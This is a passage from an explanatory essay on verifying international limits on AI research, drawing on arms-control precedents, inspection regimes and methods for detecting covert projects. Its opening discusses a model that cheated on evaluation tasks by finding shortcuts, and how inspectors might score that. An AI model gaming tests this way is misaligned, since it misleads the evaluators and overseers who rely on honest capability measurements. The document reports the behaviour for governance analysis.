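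Counting cheating as failure gives the most cautious estimate of what the model can do honestly, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving problems it avoided. Inspectors worried about hacking would still want to know about the shortcuts, since finding them also takes skill. Inspectors would have to agree on the scoring before the test, because afterwards each government would know which method favoured it. They would also have to agree on the instructions, which METR thinks can affect how often a model cheats.

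METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but inspectors could not rely on a rival laboratory's own scores in the same way. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

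### Unexplained gains in ability

If an agreement stopped both larger training runs and better methods, new models should not be much more capable than old ones. Scher suggests that outside evaluators test for gains, since a gain would indicate compute or research progress that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Such tests could help inspectors who see little of a laboratory's work, but the inspectors would need access to its models, preferably before release.

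Suppose inspectors give two models 100 tasks each, drawn at random from a large collection. Last year's model completes 48 and this year's completes 60. If the two were equally capable, the new model would get a lead that large by luck about 4 per cent of the time. With 400 tasks each and the same percentages, the chance would fall to about one in 3,000.

The larger test would make luck an unlikely explanation, but the laboratory might have given the new model better tools or more time for each answer. Inspectors could check by giving last year's model the same help. If its score rose to 60 per cent too, the new weights would not be the reason for the improvement. The new model might also have seen some of the test questions during training, so the inspectors would have to write new ones.

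If the gain survived these checks, the inspectors could ask for the new model's training records and use the ancestry tests to find out which model it came from. They might still find an innocent explanation, for example that the laboratory had used a method it knew about before the agreement but had never tried in a full training run.

Scher points out that researchers have no good way to predict how changes in compute, data and methods will affect a model's ability. Inspectors would therefore not know how much improvement to expect from permitted work. Scher treats a gain as a reason to investigate further, and ranks looking for such gains eleventh among his twelve methods for monitoring declared organisations. A lack of improvement would be even weaker evidence that research had stopped, because a laboratory could discover a better method and leave it out of every model that inspectors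 tested.

### What Article VIII would restrict

To judge research, inspectors need a rule that defines what the agreement restricts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

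Article VIII of the draft restricts research only if it would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It lists four kinds:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it
- methods for training across scattered sites that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that would evade the compute limits
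- advances in making AI chips
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, is exempt as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify all restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to open controlled research to the division's review, and the ban on prohibited research would extend to funding, teaching and publishing it. But Article VIII gives no test for choosing between the two categories. It leaves that to the division, which could also change its classifications later, so a laboratory might have to stop a project that was legal when it started.

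A few changes to the treaty's wording might give the division a very different job. Article VIII of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models if they would improve capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The improvement need not be significant, and applications are not exempt. The article also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, whereas the MIRI draft restricts such research only if it would advance superintelligence or undermine verification.

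### Three invented projects

The first item on MIRI's list covers only training methods, so it seems to allow a project that halves the cost of running a laboratory's existing models. However, Scher and colleagues say in their notes that the prohibition would need to cover advances in inference too.

Savings on inference are a concern because a laboratory can use them to let a model try each problem more often. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of success. The new method allows twenty attempts for the same money, which raises the chance to 88 per cent. The laboratory could then train another model on the correct answers. An inspector could reasonably call the method either a cost saving or an advance in capability. The If Anyone Builds It text would almost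 certainly restrict the method, because it makes AI more efficient to use.

In the second project, a safety team trains a model to check its reasoning for mistakes and flag uncertainty. The model makes fewer false claims, and its score on difficult mathematics rises from 60 to 70 per cent. Article VIII has no general exemption for safety research, so the division would still have to decide whether the ten-point gain is a significant step towards superintelligence.

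Prohibiting this work could defeat part of the agreement's purpose, which is to delay superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Allowing it without conditions would encourage laboratories to describe ordinary capability research as safety research. This work seems to belong in the controlled category. The team could test the method on small models while the division monitored how much the models' general abilities improved.

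The third project is a dataset for medical coding, which means assigning standard diagnosis and billing codes to patients' records. The laboratory collects 200,000 doctors' notes with the correct codes. If the dataset contains only notes and codes, it looks clearly exempt. If the laboratory adds a detailed explanation of how an expert chose each code, including how she applied a long rule book with many exceptions, a model trained on these explanations might also get better at interpreting tax law.

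Inspectors could test this by training two small models in the same way, one with the dataset and one without, and comparing them on tasks unrelated to medicine. If they performed equally well, the inspectors would have some evidence that the exemption applied, although a larger model might learn more from the same explanations. They would also have to decide whether a dataset counts as a training method at all, since Article VIII does not mention data. Scher expects negotiators to have trouble defining improvements in data. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may produce it or the subjects it may cover.

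### Is there a workable boundary?

A sceptic could argue that no definition, however carefully negotiators wrote it, would resolve these cases. Researchers don't know what they will find, so nobody can reliably classify a project in advance. Even the results may not settle how to classify it, because the benefit of some methods varies with the size of the training run. Suppose a new method saves 5 per cent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 15 per cent at 10²¹ and 25 per cent at 10²². An inspector who saw only the first result would think the method trivial. The saving might keep growing or level off in larger runs, but the agreement would forbid the runs above 10²⁴ FLOP that could show what happens at the largest scale.

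The judges would also represent rival governments. Each government could use words such as "significantly" to condemn the other's research and protect its own. Even British and American specialists, who were on the same side, disagreed about Russia's biological laboratories.

But leaving research out of the agreement has a drawback too. Barnett found that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of new methods, and thinks governments would probably need to combine caps with other measures, such as laws. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that they would likely need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and that these restrictions would probably be hard to verify. An imperfect boundary could still be useful if it stopped the most important work and the parties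 had a way to settle disputes about the rest.

Negotiators could make the boundary clearer by listing what is allowed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated all data on making atomic weapons as restricted unless a government commission decided that it was safe to publish. An AI agreement could similarly include a public list of permitted research and require a ruling on anything else. Ordinary medical coding could go on the list, perhaps with limits on the size of the model and the kind of data. Researchers would know what was allowed, but anyone with a new idea would have to wait for permission, and the list would always be somewhat out of date.

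Scher discusses a similar list of approved models, the only ones that chips would run, because inspectors cannot rule out that an unfamiliar model could carry out banned research. The chips would have to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent is the software locks that publishers use to stop people copying films and programs, which have a poor record.

He also gives an example of a rule that, like UNSCOM's limit on diameter, uses simple proxies. To prevent AI systems from automating research, an agreement might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could measure the share of code fairly easily if they had the real training data. The limit on test scores would be much weaker, because a low score does not show that a model lacks the ability.

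Inspectors could also review research before it begins. Laboratories would register their plans, and the inspectors, perhaps with automated help, would look for projects likely to break the rules. Hospitals and drug companies already submit research on people for advance review, although Scher thinks an automated system could be much faster. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, because a laboratory caught doing banned research would have to show that the reviewers had approved it. Failing to register the project would itself be a serious breach.

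Reviewers would often have to guess how a project would turn out. They could reduce the problem by attaching conditions to their approval. For example, they might let the safety team use up to 10²¹ FLOP but require it to stop and report if its model's scores on unrelated tasks rose by more than five points. The laboratories could also submit their results for a second review before publication.

Scher thinks checking large training runs for new methods would be especially valuable. A laboratory would submit its code before using a monitored data centre, and inspectors would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to the most advanced AI. A team could still discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but would have difficulty using it in a large training run. Such checks would make the inspectors' job easier, because they could often ask whether a method existed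 when the agreement took effect instead of predicting where it might lead.

Inspectors would need a catalogue of existing methods, including those that laboratories had never published. A laboratory could give inspectors a hash of each unpublished method on the first day and reveal a method only when it wanted to use it. Without such a record, the laboratory could claim that any new method was an old one it had kept secret.

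A check of this kind would probably detect the safety team's method, which changes how the model learns, but it would miss the cheaper inference method, which changes nothing in the training code. Inspectors would have to examine the training data separately to notice the medical explanations. If a laboratory combined three well-known methods in a way nobody had tried, inspectors would still have to decide whether the combination counted as new.

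## How much an inspector may see

An inspector has to read a training method to decide whether it is new, and her government may then be able to use it. The laboratory would therefore want to show her as little as possible, while her government would want her to see enough to be confident that nobody was cheating. Negotiators of agreements on warships, missiles and chemical plants have faced the same conflict and have sometimes found a way around it.

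### The least and the most a state can show

People often explain the shortage of arms control agreements by the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can remove the fear by letting the other side look. They ask why states so often refuse. Their argument has five steps:

1. Both states would be better off with a limit, because they would save the cost of arming or of responding to the other's weapons.
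2. A state will keep to the limit only if the other would probably catch it cheating.
3. Satellites and spies can sometimes provide that assurance. If they can't, the state has to let the other side in.
4. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, some of which would help their government in a war or an arms race.
5. If they see too much, their government will gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

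An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of openness reveals enough to deter cheating but too little to be worth exploiting.

Coe and Vaynman turn this into a bargaining model. If we ignore a small discount for delay, a state will keep the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the state's expected gain from cheating. A period of secret work costs *k* and has a probability λ of producing the weapon, which would be worth *G*. The left side is the state's expected loss. *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance. The state loses it if the weapon works and becomes known, or if the other side detects the unfinished work. The probability of detecting unfinished work is τ.

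With invented values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G*, 1 for *k* and 10 per cent for λ, the work's chance of success, the other side needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting the work. If λ is 15 per cent, the minimum rises to 76 per cent. If inspections that gave more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would also reveal secrets worth exploiting, the two states could agree to limit the slower programme, with its 10 per cent chance of success, but not the faster one.

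Surprisingly, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Two of the model's assumptions make this too optimistic for AI. The first is that arming only uses up resources. AI research also produces things people want to buy, so a state that stops it gives those up. The second is that a successful weapon becomes public at once, because its owner wants to bargain with it. A laboratory with a much better AI system might prefer to use it in secret.

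Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that espionage becomes the main obstacle only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that this openness can depend on whether the states can check each other's compliance.

#### Battleships and missile factories

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, whom Britain opposed. Its Admiralty admitted privately that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". If France had found this out, it would have had less faith in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An AI laboratory might also refuse inspectors to hide that it was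 further behind than its rival believed.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile facility at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept the same inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, they proposed access to a single production plant and devised a sensor for its exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the check good enough.

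Coe and Vaynman use these cases to show that the conflict between assurance and secrecy determines which limits states accept. The officials' statements support this, though officials may also cite secrecy when they object for other reasons. By the late 1980s, for example, the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

### Why AI looks like a bad candidate

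In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this conflict worst. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. They also consider how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors will come across. The table gives some of their examples.

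| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaties that relied on satellites | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspection or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone". In the late 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban weapons that attack satellites, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Letting Soviet inspectors examine it and other space systems would have exposed sensitive military and commercial technology.

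Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and the same methods will be useful in many weapons and products. They suggest that governments might do better to regulate how others use AI than what AI they possess, although governments could then respond only after the harm was done.

This is a good argument against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. It applies less well to a cap on all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a run was for. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell civilian lorries from army transport. Such a ban would have done enormous damage to their economies. A cap on AI training would also harm the civilian economy, but perhaps only as much as frightened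 governments would accept.

Inspectors enforcing restrictions on research would again have the difficult task of distinguishing permitted projects from banned ones, as with the medical coding dataset. Even under a simple cap, inspectors would come across unrelated secrets in the data centre.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, and only five were ever in the dead zone. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, a category that may better describe much of AI. Their prediction is plausible, but it rests on a few cases that differ from AI in important ways.

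### When the evidence is the secret

An AI inspector checking whether a laboratory used a banned method may have to read the code, and a skilled reader could later reproduce the method from memory, even after handing back her notes. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can weigh a drum of uranium without learning how to enrich it.

A count of chips reveals only how much computing a laboratory can do. A scheduler log adds the timing and size of its experiments, and the training code and weights reveal far more. But inspectors would need the more revealing records to answer the harder questions. For example, they could use a log to show that a run stayed under a cap, but not that its method was permitted.

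A laboratory's records may also contain other organisations' secrets. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn which facilities support national security work, and how quickly the country could put more computing power to use in a crisis.

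A government could reduce this exposure before admitting inspectors. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. This would help protect military secrets, but a laboratory can't easily separate its research methods from the records that describe them.

### Inspectors and coup plotters in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq in the 1990s could not have found a safe level of openness. While UN inspectors were looking for weapons, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Organization, which hid weapons papers, also guarded him. Anyone who investigated it thoroughly would have learned how to get past his guards.

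Weapons inspections in Iraq did put Saddam Hussein's regime at risk. Coe and Vaynman, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to a request from inspectors would endanger the regime. When he refused requests, senior American officials mostly saw this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

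In the early 1990s Iraq was hiding weapons and documents, and it meant to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far when they say that, without the fear of a coup, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. But that fear is a good explanation for some of the later obstruction, especially at the palaces.

A government can use an inspection for spying even if most of the inspectors are honest. It can recruit one member of the team, or take advantage of a visit without telling the others. A rival's inspectors inside an AI company could find out which engineers had debts, who was angry with the management and how the security staff monitored the network. Their intelligence service would then know which employees to approach, even if the inspectors never copied any code.

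### Who sends the inspectors?

One remedy is a neutral body that sees everything and tells the governments only whether each is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out. That trust would be hard to win because US intelligence used UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, to spy on the Iraqi government.

Two teams studied who has done such work, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, say these come from 33 treaties, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count 31 agreements. Neither team explains the difference, but their percentages agree.

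| | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
| Parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body inspects | 5% | 47% |

An agreement between the United States and China would therefore follow precedent if each country sent its own inspectors, though they would also have the strongest reason to spy. The 61 mechanisms are weaker precedent than their number might suggest, because several can belong to the same treaty and negotiators often copy earlier texts. The figures also reflect what governments agreed to, which may not be what worked best.

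Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies tend to get access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other look more closely at particular items. An audit of research would need both, since inspectors would have to search a whole archive and then read some files in detail. International bodies run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall.

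Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members. It would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and send people to investigate anomalies. Chennery's team would instead begin with governments overseeing laboratories under bilateral arrangements, and prepare an international body for later. This second plan could start sooner, but rivals would read each other's files until the international body was ready.

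An international body would also have trouble keeping its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who had spent three years reading several laboratories' training code would be a very attractive recruit for any of them. The body could forbid her to take such a job, but stopping her from giving them advice would be much harder.

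### Managed access in chemical plants

The chemical industry had similar worries when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemicals had few military uses but a great many commercial ones, and that companies pressed for limits that would protect their trade secrets.

The convention's solution was managed access. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists. It may also ask inspectors to enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. If it gives less than full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

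Some of these rules would suit an AI laboratory. Staff could hide customers' names and let inspectors read code on a screen without copying it. A program could check the code for methods on an agreed list and report only whether it found any, much as a chemist could report only whether a sample contained listed chemicals. Methods would be harder to detect than molecules, which have a fixed structure, because programmers can write the same method in many ways.

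Limits on the number of files would have a clear cost. If inspectors may choose 20 of a laboratory's 100 projects, the laboratory keeps four fifths of its projects private, but the inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of picking a single banned one. If five projects contain evidence of the violation, the chance that they pick at least one is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68 per cent.

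Covering a machine works well when the inspector needs to see something else in the room, but not when she came to check the code on that machine. The challenge procedure also has no record of success, because nobody had carried out such an inspection when Baker and colleagues discussed it in 2025.

### Have the secrets already leaked?

Advocates of whole-lab inspection, who would let a rival's inspectors read nearly everything, think these protections matter less than they seem to. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal most of what inspectors would see. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on internal channels that many colleagues can read. Intelligence services can bribe or coerce employees, break into networks and plant spyware in hardware before it reaches the lab. A country that tried to race ahead would lose its secrets anyway, so it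 would give up little by showing them to inspectors.

According to the commentary, privacy-preserving equipment is also unlikely to be ready in time. A government with physical access to a monitoring device might extract its secret keys or use a laser to change individual bits in its memory. Research to prevent this could take years, while human inspectors could start as soon as the two governments agreed. Engineers could use any time the inspectors gained to develop better equipment.

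A secret that a rival already has needs little protection, and it would be odd to give up a valuable agreement to save it. But an inspector with permission to read everything could learn more than a spy who steals some secrets. A spy may get one team's notes, out of date and without the failed experiments that explain them, while an inspector could read the current version and ask its author what it meant. Laboratories can also improve their security against spies, but a treaty that guaranteed access would make the loss of secrecy permanent.

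If each state's spies could already read the other's research, as the argument assumes, they could also check compliance without inspectors, the way they did with battleships. Advocates might answer that spies see enough to copy a method but too little to rule out a hidden project. That is reasonable, but it means inspectors would learn a good deal that spies had missed.

Inspections would also be riskier for some parties than for others. The leading laboratory would have more technical secrets to lose, and a government that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to share them. But Coe and Vaynman expect more closed societies to lose more from inspections, because less about them is already public. By that reasoning, Beijing might worry most about what inspectors would learn about the state, while Washington might worry most about revealing its companies' methods.

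### Giving the inspector only an answer

Advocates of privacy-preserving verification would tell the inspector only whether the laboratory had complied, without showing her the files. The missile sensor worked in much the same way. An AI laboratory could commit to its records with hashes and let a program examine them on a computer that both sides trusted. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers commit to all their checkpoints and intermediate training data with at least one independent body, without revealing them.

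Deciding whether a project counts as banned research is harder to automate than checking numbers, because the reviewer has to understand the text. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes one way to do it. An AI model reads a collection of files inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep even the computer's owner from seeing or changing what happens inside. The model can use tools to look through the code, and then issues a signed answer without the raw data. In tests, the system distinguished collections that complied with a rule from ones that did not.

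The design has two versions. One runs a small model entirely inside the protected processor, which gives the most privacy. The other sends some of the information to a more capable model run by an outside company, because small models often can't handle harder questions. Rival states would have trouble agreeing on that company, as they would on any AI reviewer. A good enough local model would at least keep the files away from outsiders. Scher and Thiergart think automated review of sensitive information could be especially effective, but say it depends on AI systems becoming more capable and safer.

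A bare answer would also be hard to use in a dispute. If the program reports a violation, the accused government will say the program made a mistake, and the accuser will have no evidence to show anyone. The parties could let a small joint panel read only the files behind a disputed answer. That would expose far less than inspecting the whole laboratory, but the laboratory would still have to show the panel some secrets to clear its name, and a hostile government could raise disputes to see them.

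Short answers can also reveal a lot. Suppose inspectors know only that a training run used between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, and may ask whether it exceeded any threshold they choose. Each yes or no lets them halve the range on a logarithmic scale. After ten questions they have narrowed it to one of 1,024 intervals, and know the size of the run to within about 0.7 per cent. The agreement could prevent this by fixing one threshold in advance, but inspectors could not then follow up a suspicious answer with a different question.

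### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley thinks improvements in AI could make the conflict worse. Software that can find a banned training run in a laboratory's records might also use a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use to estimate how often the laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers, the reports might reveal when its next model is due. Inspectors could also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better software, so a laboratory would have to guess what future systems could extract from today's records.

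He describes a cycle in which a government worried about such inferences provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would reveal more and worry the first government further.

In one of Daley's examples, from 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, not a calculation by seismologists. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

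The cycle need not continue. American and Soviet negotiators ended a similar cycle over missiles by inventing a better sensor and accepting that it might miss some cheating. Daley's account relies on history and reasoning, and doesn't measure how much AI improves either detection or spying. If AI improved detection more, governments could share less data and still have enough assurance.

His main proposal, which he calls filterability, is that inspectors should be able to obtain evidence of compliance separately from other secrets, and that the inspected side should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore the other secrets would not be enough. He cites recent work that measured and reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but thinks it falls well short of showing that a whole verification regime could withstand a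 hostile state.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that offers part of what Daley wants, although it is designed for people who entrust their data to an AI service. Before the system releases anything, it must record whose data it is, what it is releasing and who will receive it. If it can't make the record, it must not release the data. Owners can later ask for all the records about them, but the system does not guarantee that they will get a reply. It is also meant to detect any attempt to alter, delete or roll back an entry.

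A laboratory could see from such a record that inspectors had received, for example, 40 yes-or-no answers and two pages of code. It would not know what they had worked out from those pages, or what their government had learned by adding information from its satellites and spies. Daley accepts that no procedure can prevent this.

### Tests that could narrow the disagreement

Some of these disagreements concern facts that researchers could investigate before any treaty. To find out how much each side already knows of the other's methods, laboratories in both countries could deposit dated hashes of their unpublished methods with a neutral body, then reveal the methods once they were out of date and compare the dates. If most methods had reached both sides within a few months, whether through theft or independent discovery, an inspector could give little away. If many had stayed secret for years,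 the case for whole-lab inspection would be much weaker.

Other tests could measure how much a verification system reveals. One team of analysts would get public information about a laboratory, and a second would get the same information plus the system's answers. Both would try to predict the date of the next model, the number of chips it used and the main changes in its training. If the second team did no better, the answers probably revealed little that such analysts could use. Researchers would have to repeat the test as software improved, since the answers might then reveal more.

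Researchers could also compare levels of access by having inspectors search for invented violations. If a team with full access found 180 of 200 and a team with managed access found 150, the restrictions would have hidden 30 violations. The researchers could then give the second team one more kind of record at a time to see which helped most. To test the trusted computers, each country would have to give the other's best engineers physical access to the machines, as the treaty would, and let them try to break them.

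Daley wants the two countries to begin joint or parallel testing before their negotiating positions harden. The closest precedent is an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods that governments later used to verify the nuclear test ban. AI changes too quickly for that pace, so he proposes short rounds of tests that researchers can revise. Governments would still have to decide whether protecting secrets justified restrictions that caused inspectors to miss 30 more violations.

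## Research that is missing from the declared records

Inspectors could receive every file a laboratory had declared, unredacted, and still miss a banned project, because the laboratory's logs and payroll cover only what happens there. If the same government has a second team in another city with its own chips, that team might not appear in any of those records.

Inspectors may also miss copies of a model's weights. They can hash every copy they find and watch the staff delete it, but someone may have made another copy before they arrived. Inspectors can't search or delete a researcher's memory either. If she worked on a training method before an agreement banned it, she will still know how it works, even if she fully obeys the ban.

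But someone would need chips to use the hidden weights or test the remembered method. Holding an 800-gigabyte model in memory takes at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most proposed ways to find undeclared research therefore involve looking for chips or for people who know about the project.

### Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 paper, the source of many ideas in earlier sections, lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research. Scher puts eight under covert projects, twelve under declared organisations and five under declared chips. The remaining three are meant to stop capable models, methods and data from spreading. He also includes a few measures that might make violations less likely without detecting anything themselves. For example, leaders could publicly order their officials to report secret AI projects, as the director of the CIA ordered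 his staff in 1973 to report activities outside the agency's charter.

Within each group, Scher ranks the mechanisms by priority. For covert projects, he puts whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence on known high-risk targets and intelligence to find unknown ones. Interviews, search warrants, orders from leaders, lie detection and sting operations rank lower. The ranking is his informal judgement of costs and benefits, so a mechanism may rank highly partly because it is cheap and ready to use. Nobody has measured how often any of these mechanisms would catch a hidden AI project.

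Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, because a team could use one both to test ideas and to run AI models that do research. He is more hopeful about declared organisations, where software could review code and the work that AI models do. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions on research.

Many of the mechanisms have precedents in other fields. Scher and colleagues warn in their draft agreement that a precedent is evidence that governments can adopt a measure, but not that it will work against AI.

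### Whistleblowers

The best-known model for rewarding whistleblowers is that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It pays people between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties. According to Scher, it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing its customers' money. The firm settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million.

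Someone who reported a secret AI project to a rival government would risk much more than her job. *Article X* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, discussed earlier, would therefore require governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and help them travel safely. It would also cancel any contract terms that forbade such reports and make retaliation a violation of the treaty.

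A whistleblower could reveal almost anything about a project, including where it was, who worked on it and what they had discovered. A government may also disclose a lot merely because it expects an insider to talk, as Iraq did in August 1995 after Hussein Kamel left for Jordan. There are signs that employees of Chinese AI companies will sometimes speak out, though complaining about a company is much less dangerous than exposing a state secret. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has drawn attention to an anonymous account of how Huawei developed its Pangu models, which was posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

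Baker and colleagues point out that the effectiveness of such a programme depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each person who knew about a hidden project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 per cent for 200 people but only 18 per cent for 20. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and warn them all about the same punishments.

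Money and asylum would also attract people with false or exaggerated stories. Inspectors would need details they could check, such as an address or the serial number of a chip, before they accused anyone.

### Interviews

Inspectors could also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and interviews with Iraqi scientists helped UNSCOM find gaps in Iraq's account of its nerve agents. Two members of an AI team might give different dates for the same experiment, or a researcher might be unable to explain what he had worked on for the past year.

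Interviewing every important researcher would be a large but feasible job. If there were 20,000 of them and each interview took four hours including preparation, the total would be 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people. The inspectors would first need a list of researchers, and the people in a secret project might not be on it.

Routine interviews would also help whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues note that a government might stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person conversations as a remedy. If everyone had to attend one, someone with something to report would not attract attention by going. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but few people would expose a state project with an official present.

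Some people would lie successfully. Scher suggests research into better lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency use the polygraph on their own staff, but scientists have not established that it is a reliable way to screen people. He thinks even a weak signal could help inspectors decide where to look next. It would be a poor basis for an accusation, because honest people can fail the test.

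Investigators could also pose as organisers of a secret project and offer researchers jobs or try to rent chips. Police already use such stings against drug dealers and terrorists. An AI sting could expose someone willing to break the rules, but it would be less likely to uncover a state project that recruited only people its officials already knew.

### International search warrants

If a tip named a particular researcher or office, inspectors could ask for a warrant to search the property, files and computers, as domestic police routinely do. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve warrants, to prevent governments from protecting their own researchers or searching a rival's at will.

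A search could turn up undeclared notes and experiments, but a judge would need some evidence before approving it. The search would also depend on local police to gain entry, and an officer could warn the suspect. Scher therefore takes the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections as a model for acting at short notice.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. According to *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021), the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No state has requested such an inspection since the convention came into force in 1997.

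By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) explains that governments have to consider the politics of a request, the secrecy of their intelligence sources, and the risk that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

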